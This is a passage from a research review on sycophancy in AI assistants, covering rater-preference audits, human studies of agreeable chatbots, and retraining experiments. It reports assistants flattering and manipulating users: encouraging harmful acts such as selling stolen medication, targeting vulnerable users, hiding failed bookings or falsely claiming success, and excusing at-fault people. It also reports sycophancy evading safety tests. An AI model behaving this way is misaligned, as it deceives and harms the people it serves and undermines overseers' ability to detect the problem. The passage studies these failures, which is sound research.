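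The step from ratings to reward follows from the Bradley–Terry fit if there is enough data and the choices follow the formula. Chandra and colleagues leave this step out, since their bot's sycophancy stays at π, and Batista and Griffiths mention training on ratings only as one possible cause of agreeable behavior. For the step from reward to answers, Carroll and colleagues prove what the best policy would do, but experiments are needed to test whether ordinary training finds such a policy.

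The user's beliefs may drift in this cycle even if nothing in it aims to change them, because each round learns from a person whom the previous round affected. This could have happened with Anthropic's weekly retraining. In Bob's case, by contrast, the system accepts a loss now to get higher scores later from a changed Bob. That requires training to credit an action with ratings the person gives several steps later, which most of the closed-loop designs described earlier do not do.

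One-reply training with a frozen per-user reward contains little of either problem, though it keeps any self-agreement in the original ratings.

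## What people reward and how agreement affects them

Self-agreement matters in practice only if real raters favor answers that wrongly agree with the user, and researchers have looked for this preference in large collections of ratings. They have also run experiments to see whether agreeable answers change the people who read them, since influence matters only if this happens.

### Telling warranted agreement from unwarranted

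Agreement is often the right response. If a user says that antibiotics kill bacteria, raters who prefer a reply confirming this are not rewarding sycophancy. A simple count of how often raters prefer agreement mixes such cases with those where agreement is mistaken. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta published a grader that separates the two.

The grader, a language model, first labels each of the user's claims as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) through neutral (3) to explicit validation (6). An answer counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction, and as inappropriate pushback if it challenges a claim that deserves support. An answer can agree without saying so. If the person with the cold asks how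 to take the leftover antibiotics and gets a dosing schedule, the grader can mark the answer as implicit validation (5), even if it never says that the antibiotics will work.

Three of the researchers labeled 299 answers by hand, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged an answer that the majority had passed, so it probably overstates how often answers agree inappropriately. Results also depend on which language model does the grading. Three models given the same answers flagged between 31% and 42% of them. When judging which of two answers was more agreeable, or whether neither was, any two models gave the same verdict only 54–61% of the time. Raters still leaned toward agreement in every dataset, whichever of the three models did the grading. Random grading errors tend to make a real preference look weaker, so the true lean could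 be somewhat stronger than the measured one.

### How often raters chose the more agreeable answer

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled three public datasets and kept the 41,783 exchanges in which the user made at least one claim. HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's early crowdworker comparisons, supplied 18,060. Another 12,759 came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. The remaining 10,964 came from Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries each chose among four answers.

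The margin in the table is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
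| Invalid, from a user who invites criticism | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is mild. Even in HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, and they tied in the rest. Some of this preference is justified, because raters liked agreement with valid factual claims and disliked unwarranted correction. In Chatbot Arena, only the rejected answer contained inappropriate pushback in 6.3% of pairs, and only the preferred answer did in 2.2%.

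The exception is the 23.4-point margin in Chatbot Arena for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as the claim that a negligent landlord deserves a flood of fake reviews. But when users had invited criticism of a claim that turned out to be invalid, Chatbot Arena's margin for agreement was slightly negative, so some people who ask for correction do seem to reward it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may have good reasons to favor agreement, but a reward model trained on their ratings may still learn to favor agreement whether or not it is warranted. The five-choice fit had the same problem, because warmth and agreement always appeared together.

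The mixed pairs in Shapira and colleagues' theory correspond most closely here to pairs in which only one answer shows inappropriate agreement. Raters chose that answer about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. In the earlier worked example, with β at 2, a model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time would rise to about 32% with the HH-RLHF preference and 28% with the Chatbot Arena preference, and would stay at about 20% with the Community Alignment preference. All three results are well below the 65% produced by an assumed preference of 73%.

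The calculation is rough because it pools all pairs instead of averaging the log-odds pair by pair. The pooled figures are also of little use for understanding individuals, since a dataset with no overall preference for or against agreement could contain many people who strongly reward it and many who penalize it.

### Whether the prompt's author was the rater

If people rate answers to their own prompts more leniently than outsiders would, author-coupled datasets should have larger margins, and at first sight they do. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are both author-coupled, and Chatbot Arena's visitors type their own prompts before voting.

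Community Alignment is harder to classify because it could contain both ratings from people who wrote the prompt and ratings from people who did not. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts, and at most one of those people can have written each prompt. The annotators may often have written the other prompts themselves. The dataset's small margins therefore cannot represent what independent raters prefer.

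The two author-coupled datasets also differ greatly from each other. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's margin is 20 points above HH-RLHF's, while HH-RLHF's is less than 6 points above Community Alignment's. Something other than who wrote the prompt must account for much of this difference.

One possible explanation is how much the author cares about the answer. Anthropic's crowdworkers had little stake in the answers, whereas many of Chatbot Arena's visitors presumably brought questions of their own. The overall margin rises from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but falls from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. People with a real problem may want agreement most when a lot depends on the answer, while a paid worker who isn't affected may find it easier to recognize a risky one. If so, HH-RLHF understates how much a user's own ratings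 would favor agreement.

Other differences could produce the same pattern. Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models, and its users are more often unreceptive to disagreement. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues generated deliberately varied answers to bring out differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions also matter, since a Chatbot Arena voter may simply pick a favorite while a Community Alignment annotator thinks about values.

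Language is a less likely explanation, because Community Alignment's margin is only 0.7 points among its English examples. Its overall margin is also small, but there was some agreement with mistakes. Among annotators in the United States, the margin on invalid factual claims was 10.1 points, though this figure is based on about 125 choices. Testing the conjecture properly would require authors and outsiders to judge the same answers under the same instructions.

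### Older audits of preference data

Sharma and colleagues used a different method in 2023 to find that HH-RLHF's raters favor answers matching the user's views. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict raters' choices from these features. The model predicted 71.3% of unseen pairs correctly, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

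A test by Sharma and colleagues with mistaken users shows how outside raters can fail. For each of 266 misconceptions, they chose the most convincing answer that agreed with the user from 4,096 drafts. Five crowdworkers then compared it with a correction that explained the user's mistake. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconception, and they could not look anything up. Their preference for the correction weakened as the misconceptions became harder to recognize.

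The reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, though for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Some apparent rewards for agreement may therefore be penalties for curt corrections. Choosing the best of many drafts with this reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy, while Claude 2's reinforcement learning increased others. Sycophancy was already present before that training began, so human ratings were probably not its only source.

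Users also ask assistants for personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied these requests in *Social Sycophancy*. They built a test called ELEPHANT around the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants others to respect. It measures five behaviors, including reassurance without criticism, hedged language and acceptance of a questionable premise. For example, if someone who was nearly hit by a car while longboarding asks how to become more fearless, an answer full of tips accepts the premise that fear is the problem.

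Cheng, Yu and colleagues applied ELEPHANT to preference datasets and found that the datasets rewarded the behaviors it measures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the differences between preferred and rejected answers were statistically significant in four datasets but small. ELEPHANT counts reassurance as sycophancy whether or not the person deserves it, so a preference for reassuring answers may partly be a preference for kindness. This makes the audit weaker evidence that people reward sycophancy.

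### One conversation about a quarrel

The best evidence that agreement changes people comes from studies of personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticized the poster's behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized their actions. The agreeable chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

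All differences in the table are between participants who got the agreeable AI and those who got the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

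The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew the facts and already had an opinion, but they were still large for a single conversation. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after agreement.

Neither a warm style nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI significantly changed these effects, although participants trusted the reply less when told this. Developers are therefore unlikely to solve the problem by making an agreeable assistant sound more neutral.

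The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. They show that agreement and criticism lead people to different conclusions, but not how much agreement made people surer of themselves and how much criticism made them less sure. They measured intentions right after the exchange, so they do not show how long the change lasts.

Participants rated agreeable replies as higher quality in all three experiments, and they also said they were more likely to return to an agreeable adviser. The quality advantage was 0.46 points for real conflicts, and 0.64 and 0.90 points in the two experiments with imagined ones. People who imagined being the author therefore rewarded agreement at least as much as people with a conflict of their own. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but this counts somewhat against the idea that outside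 raters protect against sycophancy. It fits Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that an outsider may see an answer that sides with the author as more supportive.

### Conversations about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, using four language models. Agreeable chatbots made people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. Participants preferred these chatbots and often failed to notice the bias. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, validation made the conversations enjoyable. Rathje and colleagues warn that people's preference for such chatbots may create AI echo chambers, in which people mostly hear their own views repeated and strengthened.

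*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found no sign that political conversations with an AI raised people's confidence in their beliefs. Participants had personalized conversations about issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy, in which researchers had told the AI either to strengthen or to weaken the person's stated view. A comparison group had a non-political conversation. The political conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days.

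The instructions may explain part of the conflict. A chatbot told to strengthen a view has to argue for it, and hearing an argument can remind people that the matter is open to dispute, which simple agreement doesn't do. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with any claim that hearing one's own opinion repeated reliably strengthens it.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each side's position changed during a conversation. The researchers gave each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a fixed statement written by a language model, a second debated the topic with a chatbot, and a third debated it with a chatbot that had information about their background and opinions. The researchers recorded the participant's and the chatbot's positions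 before and after.

The participants' positions hardly changed, while the chatbot shifted substantially toward them. Personal information enlarged the shifts on both sides, and positions were most likely to change when participants told stories from their own lives. With fewer than 90 people per condition on average, the experiment could easily have missed a small change in opinion. Its clearest result is that a chatbot can come to agree with a user without changing the user's mind and without any further training. If an assistant is rewarded for agreement, adopting the user's view will often be easier than persuading the user.

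### Eight weeks of covert argument

Experiments with single conversations do not show whether an assistant could slowly shift a person's views over weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

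Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

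The size of the open effect fits the results of *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters across four experiments with 6,923 people. Its advantage came from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. A chatbot that waits for a topic to come up can supply far less information about it, which may be why the covert version had so little effect.

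The eight-week result is the strongest evidence against the idea that an assistant can gradually change someone's mind without their noticing. But it covers only one policy, and the chatbot argued against what people already thought, whereas a sycophantic assistant pushes in the direction the user already leans. The chatbot also didn't learn from users' reactions which arguments worked, as a system in a closed loop could.

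Users also bring up many of the subjects on which an assistant might mislead them. The person with the cold asks about antibiotics, and someone who has quarreled with a friend asks who was right. The assistant does not have to wait for a chance to raise the subject, so the experiments on personal conflicts are probably a better guide to these conversations than the one on covert persuasion.

### Ratings from people who have been misled

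An influence incentive also requires that people reward the system for changing them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and in the main versions of the study they allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower average belief.

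Participants rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative, and afterward reported more trust in AI. If developers had used those ratings as the reward, training would have favored the model that misled people. This is the closest experimental evidence that changing people's beliefs raises their ratings, as the theoretical papers assume. It does not isolate this effect, because a conspiracy theory may simply make for a more interesting conversation than its refutation. The *Science* experiments also do not isolate this effect. Agreement made people more convinced that they were right and raised their ratings of the AI, but they may have rated it highly just because it was pleasant.

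The ratings also did not reflect some of the accurate model's advantages. Arguing against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief. It also improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing for the conspiracy had little effect on the posts. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo the false beliefs, and that telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the conspiracy.

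## What happens when models are trained on users' reactions

People sometimes reward answers that wrongly agree with them or mislead them, so training on their reactions should produce more such answers. Several experiments have tested this by retraining language models on feedback, nearly always from simulated users.

### Thumbs up from simulated users

In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on simulated thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the assistant, then counted the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. Training made the assistant more likely to give replies like those with thumbs-ups and less likely to give replies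 like those with thumbs-downs. Unlike the Bradley–Terry fit, this method does not need two answers to the same prompt.

They tried it in four settings, with conversations of one or two turns.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a user who wants to gamble, steal or do something else harmful | To encourage the behavior, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
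| Political questions | Agreeing with the opinion implied by the user's question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a decision | Getting an undecided user to try something harmful, which the simulation then made a good experience | To leave out the risks and nudge the user toward it |

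The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Before training, the assistant had mostly behaved well, although it already agreed with users about politics fairly often. In one conversation after training, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted to hear that it was all right to take medication from work and sell it. The assistant called the plan clever and told her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. Harmful behavior also rose in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters.

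The therapy-talk and political-question settings mainly test what happens when users reward the assistant for going along with what they already want or believe. The booking setting doesn't require any bias in the user, because anyone who can't see the error will be pleased to hear that the booking went through.

The advice setting comes closest to an influence incentive, because the assistant changes what users do before they rate the rest of the conversation. It is also the least realistic, because Williams and colleagues built it so that harmful choices turn out well, which they acknowledge is artificial. They call what the assistant learned in all four settings "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to what a person wants or values. No simulated user came back for a second conversation, so the experiment could not show such changes. They also tried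 training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether looking further ahead makes manipulation worse.

### How one shared model can act as a personal one

Williams and colleagues next made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. These users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behavior, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behavior, while still giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

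The assistant used the same weights for everybody, but its input included notes on each user's history and character. For an input x, the average reward for an answer y is

[sum over users u of P(u | x) × r_u(x, y)]

where P(u | x) is the probability that the person is user u, given everything in the input. If the input identifies the person, this average is simply that person's own reward, so the shared model has the same incentive as a model trained for that person alone.

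Training can teach a model to encourage vulnerable users even when its input only partly identifies them. Suppose vulnerable users score encouragement at +1 and everyone else scores it at −1. If 2% of users are vulnerable and nothing in the input indicates who they are, the average reward for encouragement is 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96, and training discourages it. If the notes include a trait that is 100 times as common among vulnerable users as among everyone else, a user with that trait has about a 67% chance of being vulnerable. The average reward for encouraging these users is 0.67 − 0.33, or +0.34, so training favors encouragement when the trait appears.

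In the main experiment, the notes described vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other clues, with half the users vulnerable. When the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the assistant more careful.

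In another test, the assistant had no notes and both groups of users opened with identical messages, so it could only tell users apart by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. An assistant that targets people imperfectly can therefore also harm users who never rewarded the behavior.

The researchers asked one trained model to write out its reasoning before answering a restaurant owner who was three days off methamphetamine and thinking of taking more to get through work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model planned to recommend a small hit and described this as helping him keep his job. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it planned to warn him about relapsing. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its answer, but it shows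 how much a few words in the notes could change the advice.

Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues did not test personalizing a model with separate weights for each user, but they expect it would make the effects worse because the model would no longer have to work out whom it was talking to.

### When the model cannot tell who wants validation

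In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what a shared model learns when users' wishes are hidden. They used RLVER, an existing method for training empathetic assistants, in which the reward is a simulated user's emotional state at the end of a conversation. In RLVER's standard pool of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 0% to 50% while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model.

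They tested the trained models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Forum readers had judged half the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers barely changed this rate. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in the training pool raised it by 3 to 4 points.

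The model also sided with blameless posters more often. It could still distinguish them from at-fault posters as well as before, but its threshold for siding with anyone was lower. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce how often it sided with at-fault posters. In runs where a quarter or half of the training users wanted validation, the model sided with at-fault posters about 13 points more often than before training. The increase was 11 points when posters asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong.

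The outcome changed when Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training. The model then sided with users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became less likely than before training to excuse other posters who were at fault. Williams and colleagues found similar targeting.

The two studies' results differ on how meaningful a clue has to be to produce targeting. Williams and colleagues found that favorite colors were enough. Zhang and colleagues tried an arbitrary tag in only one run, and it did not produce targeting. That run had settled into a different pattern of rewards from the others, so the result is not conclusive.

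Giving a shared assistant a memory may therefore protect most users from the effects of other people's preference for validation, while giving those who want validation even more of it. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only single replies to written posts, and their result depends on simulated users who reliably reward replies that excuse them.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behavior by mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This had little effect, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. In therapy conversations, the safety data improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity but did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful behavior, so it looked safer than it was.

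Those tests were poor at detecting the problem. The most harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. Zhang and colleagues' trained Qwen models also scored within about 4 points of the starting model on a standard sycophancy test, even though they excused at-fault posters 6 to 25 points more often.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini read the training conversations and reject harmful ones. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was consistently best.

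In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This happened even though the filter had access to the tool's error messages, and its instructions stated that the user could not see them and that hiding an error counted as deception.

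The filter worked better on therapy conversations and political questions, where it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations. But the assistant still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained, because users gave the highest ratings to whatever came closest to the encouragement they wanted.

### A small model retrained every night

Users can also mislead a model by being polite. Kongsilp tested this in November 2026 with two small models, of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, in 127 runs that lasted up to a year. Each day, the model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night, it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. The model's instructions described it as a personal assistant for one user, but the simulated user had no stable tastes, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn reliably from reactions,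 not whether it can adapt to an individual.

Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online store where the model searches for a requested product and buys it. The untrained model scored about 13 out of 100. The table gives average scores after two weeks under different judges. The "plain" user reacted in a few fixed ways that matched the result of the purchase, while the "realistic" user sometimes gave up politely, complained gently or said nothing useful.

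| Who decided what to learn from | Simulated user | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark, using the true result | Plain | 63.2 |
| A fixed rule that never misread the user's verdict | Plain | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's words | Plain | 23.1 |
| Nobody, since the model did not train | Plain | 14.2 |
| A separate reader of reactions, first version | Plain | 39.7 |
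| The same, second version | Realistic | 22.5 |
| The same, third version | Realistic | 45.1 |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then got worse. In five runs that lasted a year, the model judged itself after reading the user's words. Its average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5. A run judged by the true result finished at 61.

The separate reader was a small language model that scored the user's reactions and stayed fixed during each run. Its second version scored polite farewells as approval. In one case, the model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this exchange the top score, so training reinforced the failure. Training on such scores caused three of the five runs to collapse after the first night.

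Kongsilp then built a third version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the benchmark's 63. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of the attempts they learned from were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for runs judged by the true result. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few attempts to learn from caused the decline.

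Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their accepted lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation ρ = −0.81, where −1 would mean that ranking the runs by share of failures exactly reversed their ranking by score). The correlation weakens to −0.61 without the runs judged by the true result. Part of it is also circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

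The first night gives better evidence because all the runs started from about the same level. Of the 20 two-week runs that used a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 0 to 3. The other 13 all ended at 28 or higher, except one that never accepted any lessons.

However, the skill was narrow. The models mostly learned to complete the purchase, and the ones that collapsed stopped buying anything. Learning one wrong behavior might do less damage to an assistant with broader abilities.

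### Thanks for work the user cannot check

On τ²-bench, a customer-service test, the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. One customer asked an agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer said everything was perfect. Kongsilp's third reader correctly interpreted this as clear approval, with 99% confidence, so the failed attempt was used as a lesson.

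In about 80% of the conversations accepted as lessons, the agent had failed at the task and the customer had thanked it. Interpreting the customer's words more accurately could not have fixed this, because the customer didn't know that the task had failed. The person with the cold would be in much the same position, because they would recover with or without the antibiotics.

After 30 days of training on customers' thanks, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. Training on true results also lowered it, to 13%, apparently because most of the successful attempts involved airline tasks and the model got worse at other kinds. With three runs of each type, the overall difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks alone, where the success rate was 2% after training on customers' thanks and 35% after training on true results.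 The smaller model did no worse when trained on customers' thanks than when trained on true results.

Kongsilp's experiment neither rewarded nor measured agreement or flattery. Its result resembles that of the booking experiment, in which users also gave good ratings to failures they could not see. The booking assistant learned to lie because lying raised its ratings. Kongsilp's model learned to repeat attempts that a reader had accepted, so a user's approval can teach a model to fail even if the model never learns to deceive.

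### Grading rules that reward agreement

Replacing the user with a machine judge does not necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on rewards from a larger language model that followed written grading rules. Claude Opus wrote the rules around 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but many of the rules rewarded agreement. The rules for supportiveness rewarded validating the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

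For each value, the researchers also wrote rules that prioritized its opposite, such as honest criticism in place of supportiveness. They then trained a separate copy of the model under each set of rules, for 1,000 steps. At every step, the model wrote eight answers to a prompt and the judge scored each from 1 to 5. Training made an answer likelier or less likely according to

(its score − average score of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight scores)

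Dividing by the standard deviation can give small differences in score large effects. If one answer scores 5 and the other seven score 4, the first is reinforced as strongly as if the others had all scored 1. A judge's slight but consistent preference for agreement can therefore have a considerable influence on training.

The researchers tested the trained models on 3,328 messages from users, using the grader described earlier for inappropriate agreement. Models trained under the value-based rules agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained under the opposite rules, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average difference was 1.66 points halfway through training and was still growing when training ended.

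A model trained under neutral rules agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time. Compared with the neutral rules, the value-based rules raised that rate by about 2 percentage points, and the opposite rules lowered it by about 1.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose these values by searching a list of 3,602 for ones likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, so they were not a fair sample. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others, such as clinical precision, reduced it. The experiment shows that a judge's instructions can create pressure to agree, but not how often developers write such instructions by accident.

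A machine judge can also pass on the preferences of the users it observes. In one version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the user's emotional state as the reward with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. The judge was not told what the user wanted, and its instructions did not mention agreement. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, models trained with 50% validation-seekers still sided with them 13 points more often than models trained with none, compared with 17 points when the reward was the user's emotional state. The judge had access to users' reactions during the conversation and probably treated their satisfaction as a sign of a good answer. Designs that use a model to interpret the user's next message could carry the same preferences into training.

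### What studies of real people have measured

No published experiment appears to have trained per-user rewards on real people over time and measured how both the model and the person changed. Several recent studies with real people have covered parts of this.

Among training studies, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closest. The researchers brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. They had used those ratings to train a version of Llama 3.1 with a separate embedding for each person, using P-RLHF. Participants compared this model blind with one trained on everyone's pooled ratings, an ordinary Llama model and one personalized only through its prompt.

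People preferred both models trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but training on individual ratings was only slightly better than training on pooled ratings. The training also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. This is direct evidence that training on real people's ratings of answers to their own prompts can increase sycophancy. It does not show that training on each person's ratings separately makes the problem worse, or that outside raters would have prevented it.

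*PRISM-X* trained its model once, on ratings that participants had already given to answers from 21 older models. The new model therefore had not influenced those ratings, and participants' later reactions to it did not feed back into training.

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulation ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real people but predicted individual choices poorly. The simulated users also raised different topics, resembled one another more than real users do, and behaved differently over long conversations. Simulated users can show that a training method can find and exploit a weakness, but they are a poor guide to how many real people have that weakness or how someone would change over months of use.

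Two other studies followed people without retraining the model on their reactions. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an assistant about relationships on five consecutive days. The assistant remembered earlier conversations, had a profile of the person from a survey, or had neither. How close people felt to the assistant and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization, although personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic assistant came to treat it as a source of advice comparable to friends and family.

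The small trial of Coco, the desktop assistant described earlier, did retrain a system on real people's reactions, but its results could have come from either a better assistant or more receptive users.

An experiment with real users would have to let an assistant keep learning from people it might be harming. Williams and colleagues gave this as one reason for using simulated users. They also cited the high cost of repeatedly deploying a model and collecting real people's feedback.

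## What existing personalized assistants show

Many commercial assistants personalize their answers by adding notes about the user, or passages from earlier chats, to the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this as common practice. It leaves the model's weights the same for everybody and needs no ratings from the user. Tests of such assistants therefore show how a model behaves when given information about the user, but not how it would behave after training on that user's rewards.

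According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT began saving notes about users in April 2024, relying on strong cues such as a request to remember something. A year later it also began drawing on past chats through a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. The 2026 version combines many conversations into a summary and updates it over time, so that a trip to Singapore first described as planned is later described as past.

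Giving a model information about a user can make it agree with them more, even without further training. A model that learned from its original raters to favor agreement has more to agree with when it has information about what the user thinks and hopes to hear.

### Two weeks of students' chats

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 students at American colleges each sent about 90 everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the poster. Each account ended by asking whether the writer was wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the writer had done anything wrong.

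The models answered with no context, with a student's whole chat history, or with a memory profile, which is a set of notes that a language model extracted from that history. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with memory profile | Change with full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
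| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the writer three times in ten without a profile and about three times in four with one. The students' histories had little to do with these quarrels, so the profiles hardly justified different verdicts.

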